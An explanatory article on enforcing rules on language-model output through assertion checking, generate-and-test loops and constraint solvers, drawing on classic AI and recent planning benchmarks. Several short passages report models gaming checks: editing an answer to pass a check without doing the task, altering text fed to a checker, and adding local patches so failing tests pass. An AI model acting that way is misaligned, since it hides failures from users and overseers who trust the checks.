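# Generate-and-test and constraint solving as ways to enforce rules on AI output

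## Three ways to hold generated output to a rule

Generate-and-test and constraint solving are two methods of finding an answer that meets stated conditions. Generate-and-test produces complete candidates and checks each one until one passes. Constraint solving starts from the conditions and rules out values that cannot belong to any answer. Both are decades older than language models, but they have a new use now that these models run inside other software, which often acts on the output before a person reads it. For example, a calendar may import a generated schedule, or a build server may compile generated code. The output then has to obey a rule, meaning a condition precise enough for a checker to test. The checker may be a short program, a test suite, a solver or a second model. A third, simpler method, assertion checking, tests the condition at one point in a program and halts the program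 or reports a failure if the condition is not met.

### Why a model's output carries no guarantee

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

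P(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability at every step. Every text therefore has some probability too, including those that break the rule. Training and a careful prompt can make those texts very rare but not impossible.

Some programs always take the most probable token, or sample only from the few most probable. This excludes many texts for being improbable, whether or not they are wrong. If the most probable tokens form a bad answer, a program that always takes them will return that answer on every run.

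Ordinary generation also never goes back to change a token, so if a model puts a talk into a forbidden slot in its final answer, that line stays wrong. Models that reason at length before answering can catch such a mistake in their reasoning and avoid it in the answer, which helps a great deal on small puzzles. But the model still samples its reasoning in the same way as its answer, so either can contain mistakes.

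### Three talks and four slots

Two questions separate the methods: when does the rule apply, and what happens if an output breaks it?

| Method | When the rule applies | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion checking | After the output | The program stops or reports the failure |
| Generate-and-test | Between attempts | The program tries again, within a budget |
| Constraint solving | During construction | No complete answer with a violation ever appears |

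In a small scheduling problem, talks A, B and C each take a slot from 1 to 4. A comes before B, B comes before C, and A may not take slot 1. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible assignments. The two ordering conditions leave four of them (1, 2, 3; 1, 2, 4; 1, 3, 4; and 2, 3, 4), and the ban on slot 1 removes the three that begin with 1, so the only solution is A=2, B=3, C=4. A current language model would solve this easily, but the problem is kept small so that a reader can count every candidate by hand.

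The natural first proposal is 1, 2, 3. Assertion checking finds A in slot 1, reports the violation and stops without producing a schedule. Generate-and-test rejects the proposal and keeps requesting new ones until it gets 2, 3, 4 or the budget runs out. Constraint solving never produces 1, 2, 3, because the solver removes slot 1 from A's domain (the set of values A may still take) before it places any talk.

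Under assertion checking and generate-and-test, the language model writes the schedule. Generate-and-test may take several attempts, and each retry is either a fresh sample, generated without the failed attempt as input, or a repair, made by editing that attempt. Under constraint solving, the solver produces the schedule, and the model usually translates a request in ordinary language into constraints that the solver can read, a task called formalisation. A program can also apply constraints to the model's own writing by blocking tokens that would break the rule.

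The three methods are less distinct than they appear in the table. Every generate-and-test loop contains an assertion, and a programmer who keeps rerunning a halted program until the assertion holds is doing generate-and-test by hand.

### Soundness and completeness

A method is sound if every answer it returns obeys the rule. It is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Achieving both is difficult, though soundness alone is easy, since a program that rejects every schedule is sound.

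Assertion checking is sound if the checker never accepts an output that breaks the rule. If a programmer codes the two ordering conditions but forgets the ban on slot 1, the checker falsely accepts the schedule 1, 2, 3. The method cannot be complete, because it stops at 1, 2, 3 even though the valid schedule 2, 3, 4 was available.

Generate-and-test takes its soundness from the checker in the same way, but its completeness depends on the generator. A loop that lists the 64 assignments in numerical order reaches 2, 3, 4 at the twenty-eighth. If the organiser now bans C from slot 4 as well, the loop tries all 64 without success, which proves that no schedule exists. A language model, however, may propose 1, 2, 3 five times in a row, and its samples are not guaranteed to cover every possibility. More attempts usually improve the odds of finding a solution if one exists, but when none exists,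 even 64,000 failures would not prove it. The *Handbook of Constraint Programming* (2006), edited by Francesca Rossi, Peter van Beek and Toby Walsh, makes the same point about search algorithms in general, that incomplete ones are often good at finding a solution but cannot show that there is none.

Constraint solving can guarantee both properties, within limits. In *Constraint Logic Programming*, Frühwirth, Herold and colleagues (1993) call a solver complete if it can decide whether any set of constraints of the kind it handles has a solution. For talks and slots this is always possible in principle, because the domains are finite and a systematic search must end. Solvers for other kinds of constraints can be incomplete. Their example is CLP(R), an early system that could decide only linear arithmetic. One query reduced to the conditions xy = 3, x = 2.5 − 0.5y and y < 3. CLP(R) returned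 these conditions with the answer "Maybe", while solvers for nonlinear arithmetic found the solution, x = 1.5 and y = 2. The "Maybe" was sound because it contained nothing false, but it didn't give the user a solution.

Time is another limit. Many solvers use backtracking, a search that undoes its latest choice when it reaches a dead end. Mackworth (1977) observed in *Consistency in Networks of Relations* that backtracking tends to take time exponential in the number of variables, both on average and in the worst case. A complete solver may therefore return its answer long after the deadline.

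For language models, the most important limit is that both guarantees cover only the constraints the solver received. If the formalisation leaves out the ban on slot 1, a solver that tries low slots first returns 1, 2, 3, which satisfies every constraint it was given. The careless checker accepted the same wrong schedule because of the same omission. Moving the rule from the checker to the solver changes how the program finds an answer, but a person or model still has to state the rule correctly.

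### Where the methods came from

Early artificial intelligence research came close to defining problem solving as generate-and-test. For Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built some of the field's first programs in the 1950s, stating a problem meant supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it meant generating a candidate that passed. They held that a generator showed intelligence by producing real solutions early. By that standard a modern language model is a very good generator, but nothing guarantees that its candidates will cover all the possible solutions.

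DENDRAL, a project whose first generator program dates from 1965, aimed to work out the structure of a molecule, chiefly from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and sorts the fragments by mass. According to Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) in *DENDRAL*, its generator could enumerate every possible structure exactly once. It had to, they explain, because a generator that missed structures would not convince a chemist, and one that repeated them would waste time or never finish. A testing program then predicted the spectrum each candidate would produce, for comparison with the one from the laboratory.

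DENDRAL was already a hybrid. A planning program looked for constraints in the data and passed them to the generator, which then skipped whole classes of structure. In one demonstration, ten items of chemical information about a compound with the formula C₁₂H₁₄O reduced the output to 47 structures. The project could not move all its knowledge into the planning stage and drop the test because, as Lindsay and colleagues explain, the theory of how molecules break up could generally exclude a structure only once it was complete. The same obstacle arises when applying a rule to half-written output, since a test suite, unlike a ban on slot 1, can't be applied until there is a program that runs.

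Assertions, by contrast, came from efforts to prove programs correct. In a course on the logic of programs, Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the subject to articles by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. Turing proposed that the programmer should make "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually", as quoted in the lecture slides *Software Specification*. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection between the steps of a program. If the truth of the proposition before each step guarantees the truth of the one after it, then by induction the final proposition holds whenever the program ends.

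Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), gave this idea a compact notation. P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q runs, R will be true when Q completes. In a worked example, Hoare takes a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction and proves that at the end x = r + y × q, with the remainder r smaller than y. The proof covers only runs that finish, so the theorem is true even if y is zero and the subtraction never ends. In terms of soundness and completeness, the proof guarantees that the program never returns a wrong quotient, but not that it returns one at all.

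More than thirty years later, Hoare, by then at Microsoft, reported in *Assertions* (2003) that the code of the Office suite contained over a quarter of a million assertions, used mainly to catch errors in test runs rather than to prove programs correct. A failed assertion triggered a dump of the program's state for a programmer to study the next morning. A run-time assertion checks only the run in which it executes, whereas a proved assertion holds on every run. Text sampled freely from a language model cannot be proved to follow a rule, because texts that break the rule have positive probability, so only run-time assertions can be used.

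Constraint satisfaction became a field in the 1970s. In Mackworth's formulation, a problem has a set of variables, a domain for each, and a set of predicates that the chosen values must satisfy together. The problem of scheduling the three talks fits this exactly. Generate-and-test searches all combinations of values, here 64 schedules. Backtracking can rule out many schedules after one failure, so when A=1 fails, it discards sixteen. But it can also repeat the same failure. In a small example from Mackworth, five variables take letters that must follow a partly specified alphabetical order. The search assigns *a* and *b* to two variables, then finds no letter strictly between them for a third. It reaches the same dead end three more times, under different earlier choices. Mackworth's remedy was to remove inconsistent values and combinations before searching for a complete solution.

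Jaffar and Maher (1994), in *Constraint Logic Programming*, describe how this work merged in the 1980s with logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the system searches for a proof. According to Van Hentenryck (1991), in *Constraint logic programming*, earlier logic programming languages used constraints passively, to test values that the program had already chosen, so they often fell back on generate-and-test or plain backtracking. The new languages used constraints to prune the search in advance. Frühwirth and colleagues described this change as a move from "generate and test" to "constrain and generate".

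Their example is a program that plans light meals of at most 10 calorie points. Pasta counts for 6 and beef for 5, so the system rejects that pairing before it considers desserts. Generate-and-test would have built and rejected two full meals with that pairing, one with fruit and one with ice cream. Van Hentenryck's harder example is the puzzle SEND + MORE = MONEY, in which each letter stands for a different digit. Trying all ten digits for each of the eight letters would give 100 million combinations. The system used propagation, which removes values that the constraints already rule out, to fix S, M and O before making any guess. It then tried 4 for E, which failed immediately, and then 5, which determined the remaining letters and gave 9567 + 1085 = 10652.

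## Assertion checking: stopping when a rule is broken

In assertion checking, the program runs the model once, tests the output once, and either passes it on unchanged or stops. It does not search for another output. For the three talks, the test takes three comparisons: A against B, B against C, and A against slot 1. The program does no other extra computation.

Stopping also makes the failure visible. If the model proposes 1, 2, 3, the organiser sees that schedule and the condition it broke, and may discover that the prompt never mentioned the ban on slot 1. A loop that retried until the model proposed 2, 3, 4 would have delivered a valid schedule but hidden the faulty prompt, so every later run would have wasted attempts for the same reason.

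Stopping matters most when the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. Suppose a task is beyond the model, and the checker accepts 5% of its failed attempts. A program that stops after one attempt returns a wrong answer 5% of the time and otherwise reports a failure, while one that allows up to ten independent attempts returns a wrong answer about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Giving the checker's error messages to the model may make this worse, because the model can then change its answer to pass the check without doing the task correctly. For example, it may respond to a message that a search query is too long by removing the name that made the search work.

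### Design by contract

As early as the 1960s, some programmers accepted the drawbacks of stopping a program when a check failed. Hoare designed a compiler for the British computer maker Elliott Brothers that checked every array subscript against its bounds while the program ran. This slowed programs significantly, but according to *Assertions*, the customers knew how often the checks failed in production and did not want even the option of removing them. Many Microsoft teams similarly left assertions in the code they shipped in later years, because continuing in an untested state risked a crash. *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) adds that assertions show an error as close as possible to where it occurred. This also helps in a chain of model calls, where a bad search query in the first step may surface only as a wrong answer in the last.

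Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, used assertions to determine who is responsible for a failure. In *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992), he compares one routine calling another to a client hiring a courier. The client must hand over a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. In software, a precondition states what the caller must guarantee and a postcondition states what the routine must deliver, so the type of assertion that is broken shows whether the bug is in the caller or the routine.

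An assertion does not repair anything. Meyer treats the response as a separate decision. The routine can restore a consistent state and then either try again or give up and report failure to its caller, which Meyer calls "organized panic". Hiding the failure is not acceptable. Meyer criticises a textbook's square-root routine that, given a negative number, printed a message and returned to its caller as though nothing had happened. The calling program, which in Meyer's example computes a missile's trajectory, would continue without any sign that the call had failed.

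A language model may not fit this scheme. A tutorial from Eiffel Software says that contracts govern the relationship between two software modules and are not meant to catch erroneous user input, which calls for an ordinary conditional. Model output resembles user input because the programmer knows that some of it will break the rule, so a violation doesn't prove that the code is faulty. The contract fits better one level up, at the routine that calls the model. That routine can guarantee its own caller either a valid schedule or an explicit failure. If it returns 1, 2, 3 without reporting a failure, it breaks the contract, whatever the model did.

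### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, extended assertions to trained models, though not yet to language models. A model assertion is a function that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, where zero means it found no problem. One assertion fires when a car briefly disappears from a video and then reappears. Another fires when the camera and the laser sensor of a self-driving car give different positions for objects, and a third when a heart-rhythm classifier switches from one diagnosis to another and back within 30 seconds. Each of the six assertions they tested took at most 60 lines of code. When an assertion fires, a program could log the event or act on it, for instance by shutting down an autopilot.

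Kang and colleagues inspected 50 random alarms from each assertion and found that 88% to 100% of them, depending on the assertion, pointed to a real error by the model. The model had assigned high confidence to some of these errors, so a monitor that relied on the model's own uncertainty would have missed them.

These percentages describe only the alarms, not the errors that raised none. If a detector never registers a parked lorry, for example, the lorry won't flicker, so the check won't raise an alarm. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence that an output is right, though failing it is strong evidence that something is wrong. A failure may also leave the source of the error unclear. When the two sensors disagree, at least one is mistaken, but the assertion doesn't identify which.

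### Assert and Suggest

DSPy is a framework for building programs from language model calls. Each call sits in a module with declared inputs and outputs. *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added two constructs, Assert and Suggest. For each one, the programmer supplies a condition and an error message, and DSPy keeps a count r of retries up to a limit R.

1. The program tests the condition on a module's output. If the condition holds, the program continues and r returns to zero.
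2. If the condition fails and r is below R, DSPy adds the failed output and the error message to the prompt.
3. Control goes back to the last module before the assertion, or to another module that the programmer has named, and r rises by one.
4. If the condition still fails when r has reached R, Assert halts the program with an error. Suggest logs a warning and carries on to the next module with the faulty output.

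An older DSPy documentation page, which lists a default limit of two retries, gives an example of a retry. The model was writing a search query for a question about an actress who had played Ophelia and appeared in the short film *The Shore*. Its first query was 114 characters long, over the limit of 100. The second prompt included that query and an instruction to keep it under 100 characters, and the model responded with a 50-character query.

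Setting R to zero makes Assert an ordinary assertion, which tests once and halts if the test fails. With any higher limit, it is generate-and-test with up to R + 1 attempts. Meyer's article contains a similar loop, in which a routine prompts a user for an integer up to five times before it fails, with the user as the generator. When someone cites results for "assertions", the benefits may therefore come from the retries.

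Singhvi and colleagues, for example, ran four case studies with questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. All four used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed. One program answered questions by searching in two steps, one wrote longer answers with citations, one generated quiz choices in JSON format, and one wrote tweets. The table compares results on 500 test questions without assertions and with Suggest and its retries. Neither setup included worked examples in the prompt.

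| Task | Rule | Rule met | Result on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step search | Queries short and distinct | 66.2% → 88.0% | Correct answers: 41.6% → 43.0% |
| Cited answers | Citations support the text | 78.8% → 90.8% | Answer included: 60.2% → 60.4% |
| Quiz choices | Valid JSON | 37.6% → 98.8% | Validity score: 30.5% → 70.5% |
| Tweets | No hashtags | 19.8% → 67.6% | Quality score: 30.5% → 30.6% |

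The model obeyed these rules far more often, but correct answers barely increased. The quiz's validity score rose more, but it consists of the same properties that the program checked, so it largely measures compliance. Retries were also not necessary for valid JSON. When DSPy's optimiser put worked examples into the prompt, without assertions, every quiz was valid JSON and the validity score reached 81.7%, higher than with retries alone. Using assertions both to choose the examples and to trigger retries raised the score to 87.2%.

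Fewer tweets had hashtags, but the share containing the correct answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, and the share faithful to the retrieved passages fell from 79.0% to 70.4%. Singhvi and colleagues suspect "conflicting suggestions", in which a later correction overrides an earlier one. A simpler fault in their printed program may have contributed. It gives the faithfulness check the text "N/A" instead of the retrieved passages, so the judge can't tell whether a tweet is faithful to them.

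All four programs used Suggest, so none of them halted on a broken rule. The studies measured how retries affected one older model and provide no evidence about whether stopping is useful.

DSPy has since dropped both constructs. Its current documentation, *Output Refinement*, lists two modules, BestOfN and Refine, as their replacements from version 2.6 onwards. Both are explicit forms of generate-and-test. BestOfN runs a module up to N times, scores each output, and returns the first whose score passes a threshold. Refine also has the model write feedback on each failed attempt for use in the next.

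The replacement changes what happens when the attempts run out. If none of them reaches the threshold, BestOfN returns the one with the highest score. In an example from the documentation, a summary should have about 75 words, and its score falls by 1/125 for each word above or below that. The threshold of 0.9 accepts summaries of 63 to 87 words. If the closest of 50 attempts has 100 words, BestOfN returns it with a score of 0.8. Returning the closest attempt is reasonable for a summary but not for a schedule with a clash. A programmer who needs the rule to hold has to add a plain assertion after the loop that tests the returned output again and stops the program if it fails.

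### Building the checks

Many instructions mix conditions that are easy to program, such as a word count, with matters of tone or topic, and writing a separate checker for every prompt is laborious. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automate this work with a system called NSVIF. A language model splits an instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine. It writes a short Python program for each constraint that code can check, such as a required keyword. For constraints that need judgement, such as a positive tone, it writes a question for a language model to answer. The solver Z3 then checks whether the verdicts satisfy the formula.

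NSVIF uses the Z3 solver only to help decide whether to accept text that already exists. This is not constraint solving in the sense of the three-talk example, where the solver chose the slots.

Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on 820 pairs of instructions and outputs, all English writing tasks. In 429 of the pairs, the output violated the instruction. When asked directly whether each output complied, GPT-4.1 falsely accepted 347 of these (81%). NSVIF, using the same model, falsely accepted 23 (5%). It also rejected 18 of the 391 good outputs, while GPT-4.1 alone rejected 2. A version that kept the formula and the solver but let the model judge every constraint falsely accepted 81, so most of the improvement came from judging the constraints separately and leaving the logic to a solver. Running code then removed most of the remaining false acceptances, partly because a Python program counts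 words that GPT-4.1 tended to estimate.

All 23 false acceptances occurred because GPT-4.1 altered the text when passing it to the checker, and the altered version satisfied the instruction. Passing the original text to the checker without a model in between should prevent this. Other errors are harder to remove. Of the 18 false rejections, 12 came from wrong judgements about matters such as tone, and one came from a constraint the model had invented. Hoare cautions in *Retrospective* that proofs cannot protect against errors in the specification, and the same applies to generated checks.

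The method also needs a capable model. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, miscategorised constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. It would then, for example, test whether a text was about education by looking for the word "education". With this model, NSVIF did worse than the simple question on F1, which penalises both false acceptances and false rejections. NSVIF scored 37.3% and the simple question scored 66.6%.

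A check is more useful for repair when it names the broken constraint. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise its answers to nine instructions it had failed to follow. When the feedback from NSVIF named the broken constraint, all nine answers passed in fewer than five rounds. When the feedback said only that the answer had failed, three still had not passed after fifteen. Nine cases is a small sample, but the result is a reason to put more than "invalid output" in an error message, even if the program stops and leaves the repair to a person.

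### When no answer is better than a wrong one

The main objection to stopping is that the user gets an error message instead of the schedule they asked for. If a model succeeds 60% of the time, a program that only checks and stops leaves 40% of its users without a schedule, although a second attempt might have worked for many of them.

Whether giving no answer is worse than giving a wrong one depends on the stakes. Let b be the benefit of a right answer and c the harm from a wrong one, and count no answer as zero. Returning an answer that is right with probability p is better on average than returning none if p · b > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently if p > c / (b + c). If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, p has to exceed 90%. A much lower p is acceptable for a brainstorming tool, but not for a program that calculates drug doses.

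If a reliable check finds that an output breaks an essential rule, p is zero, and no benefit can justify returning that output. The objection is therefore a reason to try again, but the program that stopped doesn't have to do so. Meyer compares the code that handles a failure to a fire fighter in a restaurant, whose job is to put the fire out, not to serve the meals. A person or another program with more information can take over.

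This reply assumes that someone is there to take over. Shutting down an autopilot is safe if a driver is ready to steer but may be dangerous otherwise. If there is no fallback, the designer has to add one before stopping is the cautious choice.

Stopping also helps when a request is impossible and a person is available to change it. Su and colleagues note that instructions which nothing can satisfy could lead to endless retries. For example, once the organiser has also banned talk C from slot 4, no schedule can satisfy every rule, and further attempts only delay the organiser in finding out. A program that stops at the first failure immediately reports the problem to the organiser, who is the only person who can lift a ban.

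## Generate-and-test: proposing answers until one passes

Unlike a program that stops at the first failed check, generate-and-test can make up for a model's failures with further attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p of being right, the coverage of N attempts, meaning the probability that at least one is right, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 65% for ten attempts and 99.5% for fifty. But a right answer among fifty is useful only if the program can recognise it, so the method needs a reliable checker.

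### A good guesser and a poor judge

The best-known argument for pairing a language model with a separate checker comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a huge but unreliable memory. It can suggest a plausible plan for almost any goal, but the group argues that it cannot tell whether the steps fit together. In tests the paper cites, only about 12% of the plans from GPT-4, then the best model, ran without errors and reached the goal. The paper concludes that the model should propose plans and an external program should check them.

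Kambhampati and colleagues argue against relying on the model to judge its own plans. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, but they say this holds only for procedures that really solve or check a problem, and a model recalling plausible text does neither. When they had GPT-4 colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour, it was no better at checking colourings than at producing them. Having it criticise its own work made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had happened to find and finished with wrong ones.

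A person who keeps prompting the model is not a good substitute either. If they know the right answer, they may steer the model towards it without meaning to. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. A person who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to stop prompting.

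As in any generate-and-test loop, a sound checker makes the whole system sound, while completeness depends on the model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of a generator that produces random strings. It may eventually produce the right answer, but too rarely to be useful.

A program could instead have the model translate the request into a solver's language and let the solver search for an answer. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer generate-and-test because a solver accepts only problems that its language can express, and its search may take too long. A checker only has to evaluate a finished plan, and a programmer can combine several checkers that work in different ways. For a trip, one checker might add up the prices while another simulates the journey. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to planning for NASA missions, where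 people and programs each certify that a plan is acceptable from their own point of view. They concede that a solver can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle.

In the StegPoet task from *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a model assigns a word to each number in a secret message, then writes a poem, story or essay containing those words in order. Defining a poem in the style of a particular author would be hard to do for a solver, but a program can easily check whether the message is there. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved none of 101 problems in one attempt. A generate-and-test loop raised the success rate to 46.5%, and passing the unsolved problems to the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro raised it to 87.1%.

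### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues call their design LLM-Modulo. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tested it on four scheduling tasks in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). One was Travel Planner, with 180 requests for multi-day trips.

1. The program gives the model the request, an example of a finished plan, and data on the available flights, restaurants and rooms.
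2. The model returns a complete plan in JSON, with transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day.
3. A format checker tests whether the program can read the plan and whether any field is missing. If it finds a fault, the model has to fix the format before any other check runs.
4. Other checkers test the plan against rules such as the budget and the minimum stay for each room.
5. If any of them rejects the plan, a controller merges their complaints into one message. The next prompt contains the original request, the failed plan and this message.
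6. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan, or after ten rounds.

In one example, GPT-4o mini planned a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a budget of $1,400. The merged feedback listed two faults. The plan did not meet the room's minimum stay, and the breakfast on day three was invalid or missing from the data. The model then had to use this feedback to repair the plan.

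After up to ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate on Travel Planner rose from 8.3% to 23.9%. On Trip Planning, a set of 1,600 problems about visiting three to ten cities by direct flights, it rose from 3.4% to 40%. All three models in the study improved on all four tasks. But on the 200 Trip Planning problems with ten cities, GPT-4o solved only six, up from none.

Gundawar and colleagues say that every plan the system returns is guaranteed to be correct. But they used the benchmarks' own scoring code as the checkers, so a plan that passed was generally correct by definition. A travel company would have to write its own checkers and might forget a rule. A model can help write them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write checkers from a description of each rule, the results matched the originals after minor corrections.

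Even in this study, the guarantee was narrower than it sounds. The Meeting Planning task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the checker that Gundawar and colleagues describe tests only whether each meeting can take place, so a plan that meets too few friends would pass. The Calendar Scheduling benchmark was too strict. Its scoring code accepted only one reference answer, although some problems had several valid ones, so Gundawar and colleagues rewrote it to accept them all.

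### Results with newer models

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Its success rate on Travel Planner rose from 10% to 65% within ten rounds. On 110 block-stacking problems that each needed at least 20 moves, it rose from 24% to 98% within seven rounds. The stronger model thus gained more from the loop than GPT-4o had.

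o1-preview was still poor at judging whether a problem could be solved. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 block problems impossible by adding a goal that conflicted with the others, and the model identified only 27 of them as impossible. In one case, its answer counted a goal as achieved because it had been met earlier in the plan.

By 2026, some models no longer needed help with these benchmarks. One version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of the later models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on samples of 50 problems. Unlike LLM-Modulo, the paper's loop had a model write a formal description of the problem and a solver produce the plan. The model could then repair the description in up to four steps.

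| Source | Model | Travel Planner, alone → with loop | Trip Planning, alone → with loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundawar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 8.3% → 23.9% | 3.4% → 40.0% |
| Gundawar and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% → 25.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Valmeekam and colleagues | o1-preview | 10% → 65% | 4% → 15.5% (ten cities only) |
| La Malfa and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | not tested | 5.3% → 3.3% |
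| La Malfa and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | 98.4% → 98.0% |

A loop had almost nothing to improve in Gemini 3 Flash's answers. GPT-5.4's score of 5.3% is more likely due to an ambiguous rule than to poor planning. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure, and GPT-5.4 probably did the same. The researchers' loop couldn't correct this error if its solver was given the same misreading of the rule. A checker that enforced the benchmark's convention and reported each wrong day count would have revealed the error.

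The design of the loop matters as well as the model. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a 91.1% success rate for GPT-4o on the 180 Travel Planner tasks, using separate stages for retrieving data, planning and refining, with at most eight rounds of refinement. Gundawar and colleagues reached 23.9% with the same model and ten rounds.

Newer benchmarks are harder. On *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible trip for 46.2% of 533 solvable requests. It correctly refused 97% of the impossible requests, so not all models share o1-preview's weakness with impossible block problems. It struggled most to satisfy every need the traveller had stated or implied, which it did on only 50.7% of tasks.

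The claim that models cannot judge their own work therefore no longer holds in general. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, conclude from the research that failures of self-correction are specific to particular models, prompts and tasks. An external check is still worthwhile where it is exact and easy to run. In *TravelEval* (2026), a Gemini model gave the total cost of its plan as 2,930 yuan, just within the budget of 3,000, but the listed items came to 5,420. A program that adds up the prices would always catch this error.

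### Fresh samples and repairs

LLM-Modulo relies on repair, but the older way to generate code with language models was to draw many fresh samples and select from them. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs for a problem. It ran them on the few example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. It then grouped the remaining programs by their outputs on further inputs and submitted at most ten, from different groups. AlphaCode needed this second selection because a program could pass the example tests and still fail the contest's hidden ones.

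The same checker can serve both approaches. For each of three planning tasks, Lee and colleagues wrote an evaluator that scored a plan, tested it against the rules and described its faults in words. They compared several ways of using Gemini 1.5 Flash, with a limit of 800 candidate plans per problem. One method generated up to 800 plans from scratch, while another generated ten and repaired each over up to 80 turns.

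Their own method, Mind Evolution, combined the two. It generated several new plans and repaired them. It then repeatedly selected plans, favouring those with higher scores, and asked the model to merge and improve them. It developed four groups of plans separately, but copied good plans from one group to the next and occasionally replaced the weakest groups.

| Task | One attempt | Fresh samples | Repair | Mind Evolution |
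|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 5.6% | 55.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Trip Planning | 20.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% |
| Meeting Planning | 20.8% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 85.0% |

Repair did much better than fresh samples on Travel Planner but slightly worse on the other two tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because Travel Planner has unstated rules, for example that the traveller must return home and must not visit the same restaurant twice. Only repair gives the model feedback, from which it can learn these rules.

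The coverage formula supports this explanation. If every Travel Planner problem had a 5.6% chance of success per attempt, 800 independent attempts would solve nearly all of them. The 800 attempts solved only 55.6%, so the chance must have been close to zero on many problems. Cai and colleagues point out more generally that more sampling reduces random error but may leave an error that all the samples share.

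Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* that repair tends to stay close to the current draft, and that the record of earlier attempts can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in. Fresh samples explore more widely, but each one has to get every step right from scratch. If a problem has ten steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, independently, a fresh sample succeeds only about 11% of the time. If a draft already has nine steps right, a repair can keep those and change the tenth.

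The model may also fail to make the change. In one *TravelEval* case, the model correctly identified a timing fault in a plan, but both days in its final plan still ended between 1:00 and 1:30 in the morning. The program therefore has to check the repaired answer, because the model can identify a fault without fixing it.

### Coding agents and outer loops

Programmers now use generate-and-test every day through coding agents, which are language models that can read and edit files and run commands. An agent changes the code, runs the tests and uses any error messages to make further changes. The tests act as the checker, and most retries are repairs.

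Many programmers have added a second loop around the agent, which the software engineer Armin Ronacher describes in *The Coming Loop* (2026). A program takes a task from a queue and gives it to an agent. When the agent stops, the program checks whether the task is finished. If it isn't, the program can continue the same session with a new message, start a fresh session with different context, or send the task to another machine. Continuing the session is a repair, while restarting from the original code without showing the agent its failed attempt is a fresh sample.

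Ronacher finds that these loops work astonishingly well for some jobs, such as translating a program into another programming language. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes a project in which Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Translation suits the method because the original program shows what the new one should do, and tests can compare the two. Improving a program's speed suits it too, since an agent can try a change, measure its effect and discard it if it doesn't help.

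Ronacher has had much less success with code that has to last. When a test fails, models tend to add a local safeguard instead of correcting the design that allowed the fault. Each round can add another safeguard, which makes the code look more robust but harder to understand. This is one programmer's experience, but it follows from how the loop works, because a badly designed program passes as easily as a clear one if the tests check only behaviour.

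Ronacher also points out that the signal keeping a loop running does not have to be objective. Many successful loops use another language model as judge or organiser. Such a loop can be productive, but it loses the guarantee that Kambhampati and colleagues wanted, because the judge may accept work that breaks the rule.

### Proof assistants

Mathematics has some of the strongest checkers available. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier results. A small core program called the kernel does the final checking, so a mathematician who trusts the kernel can accept a proof from any source, including a model that often makes mistakes. In 2026, AI systems produced new mathematics that proof assistants checked.

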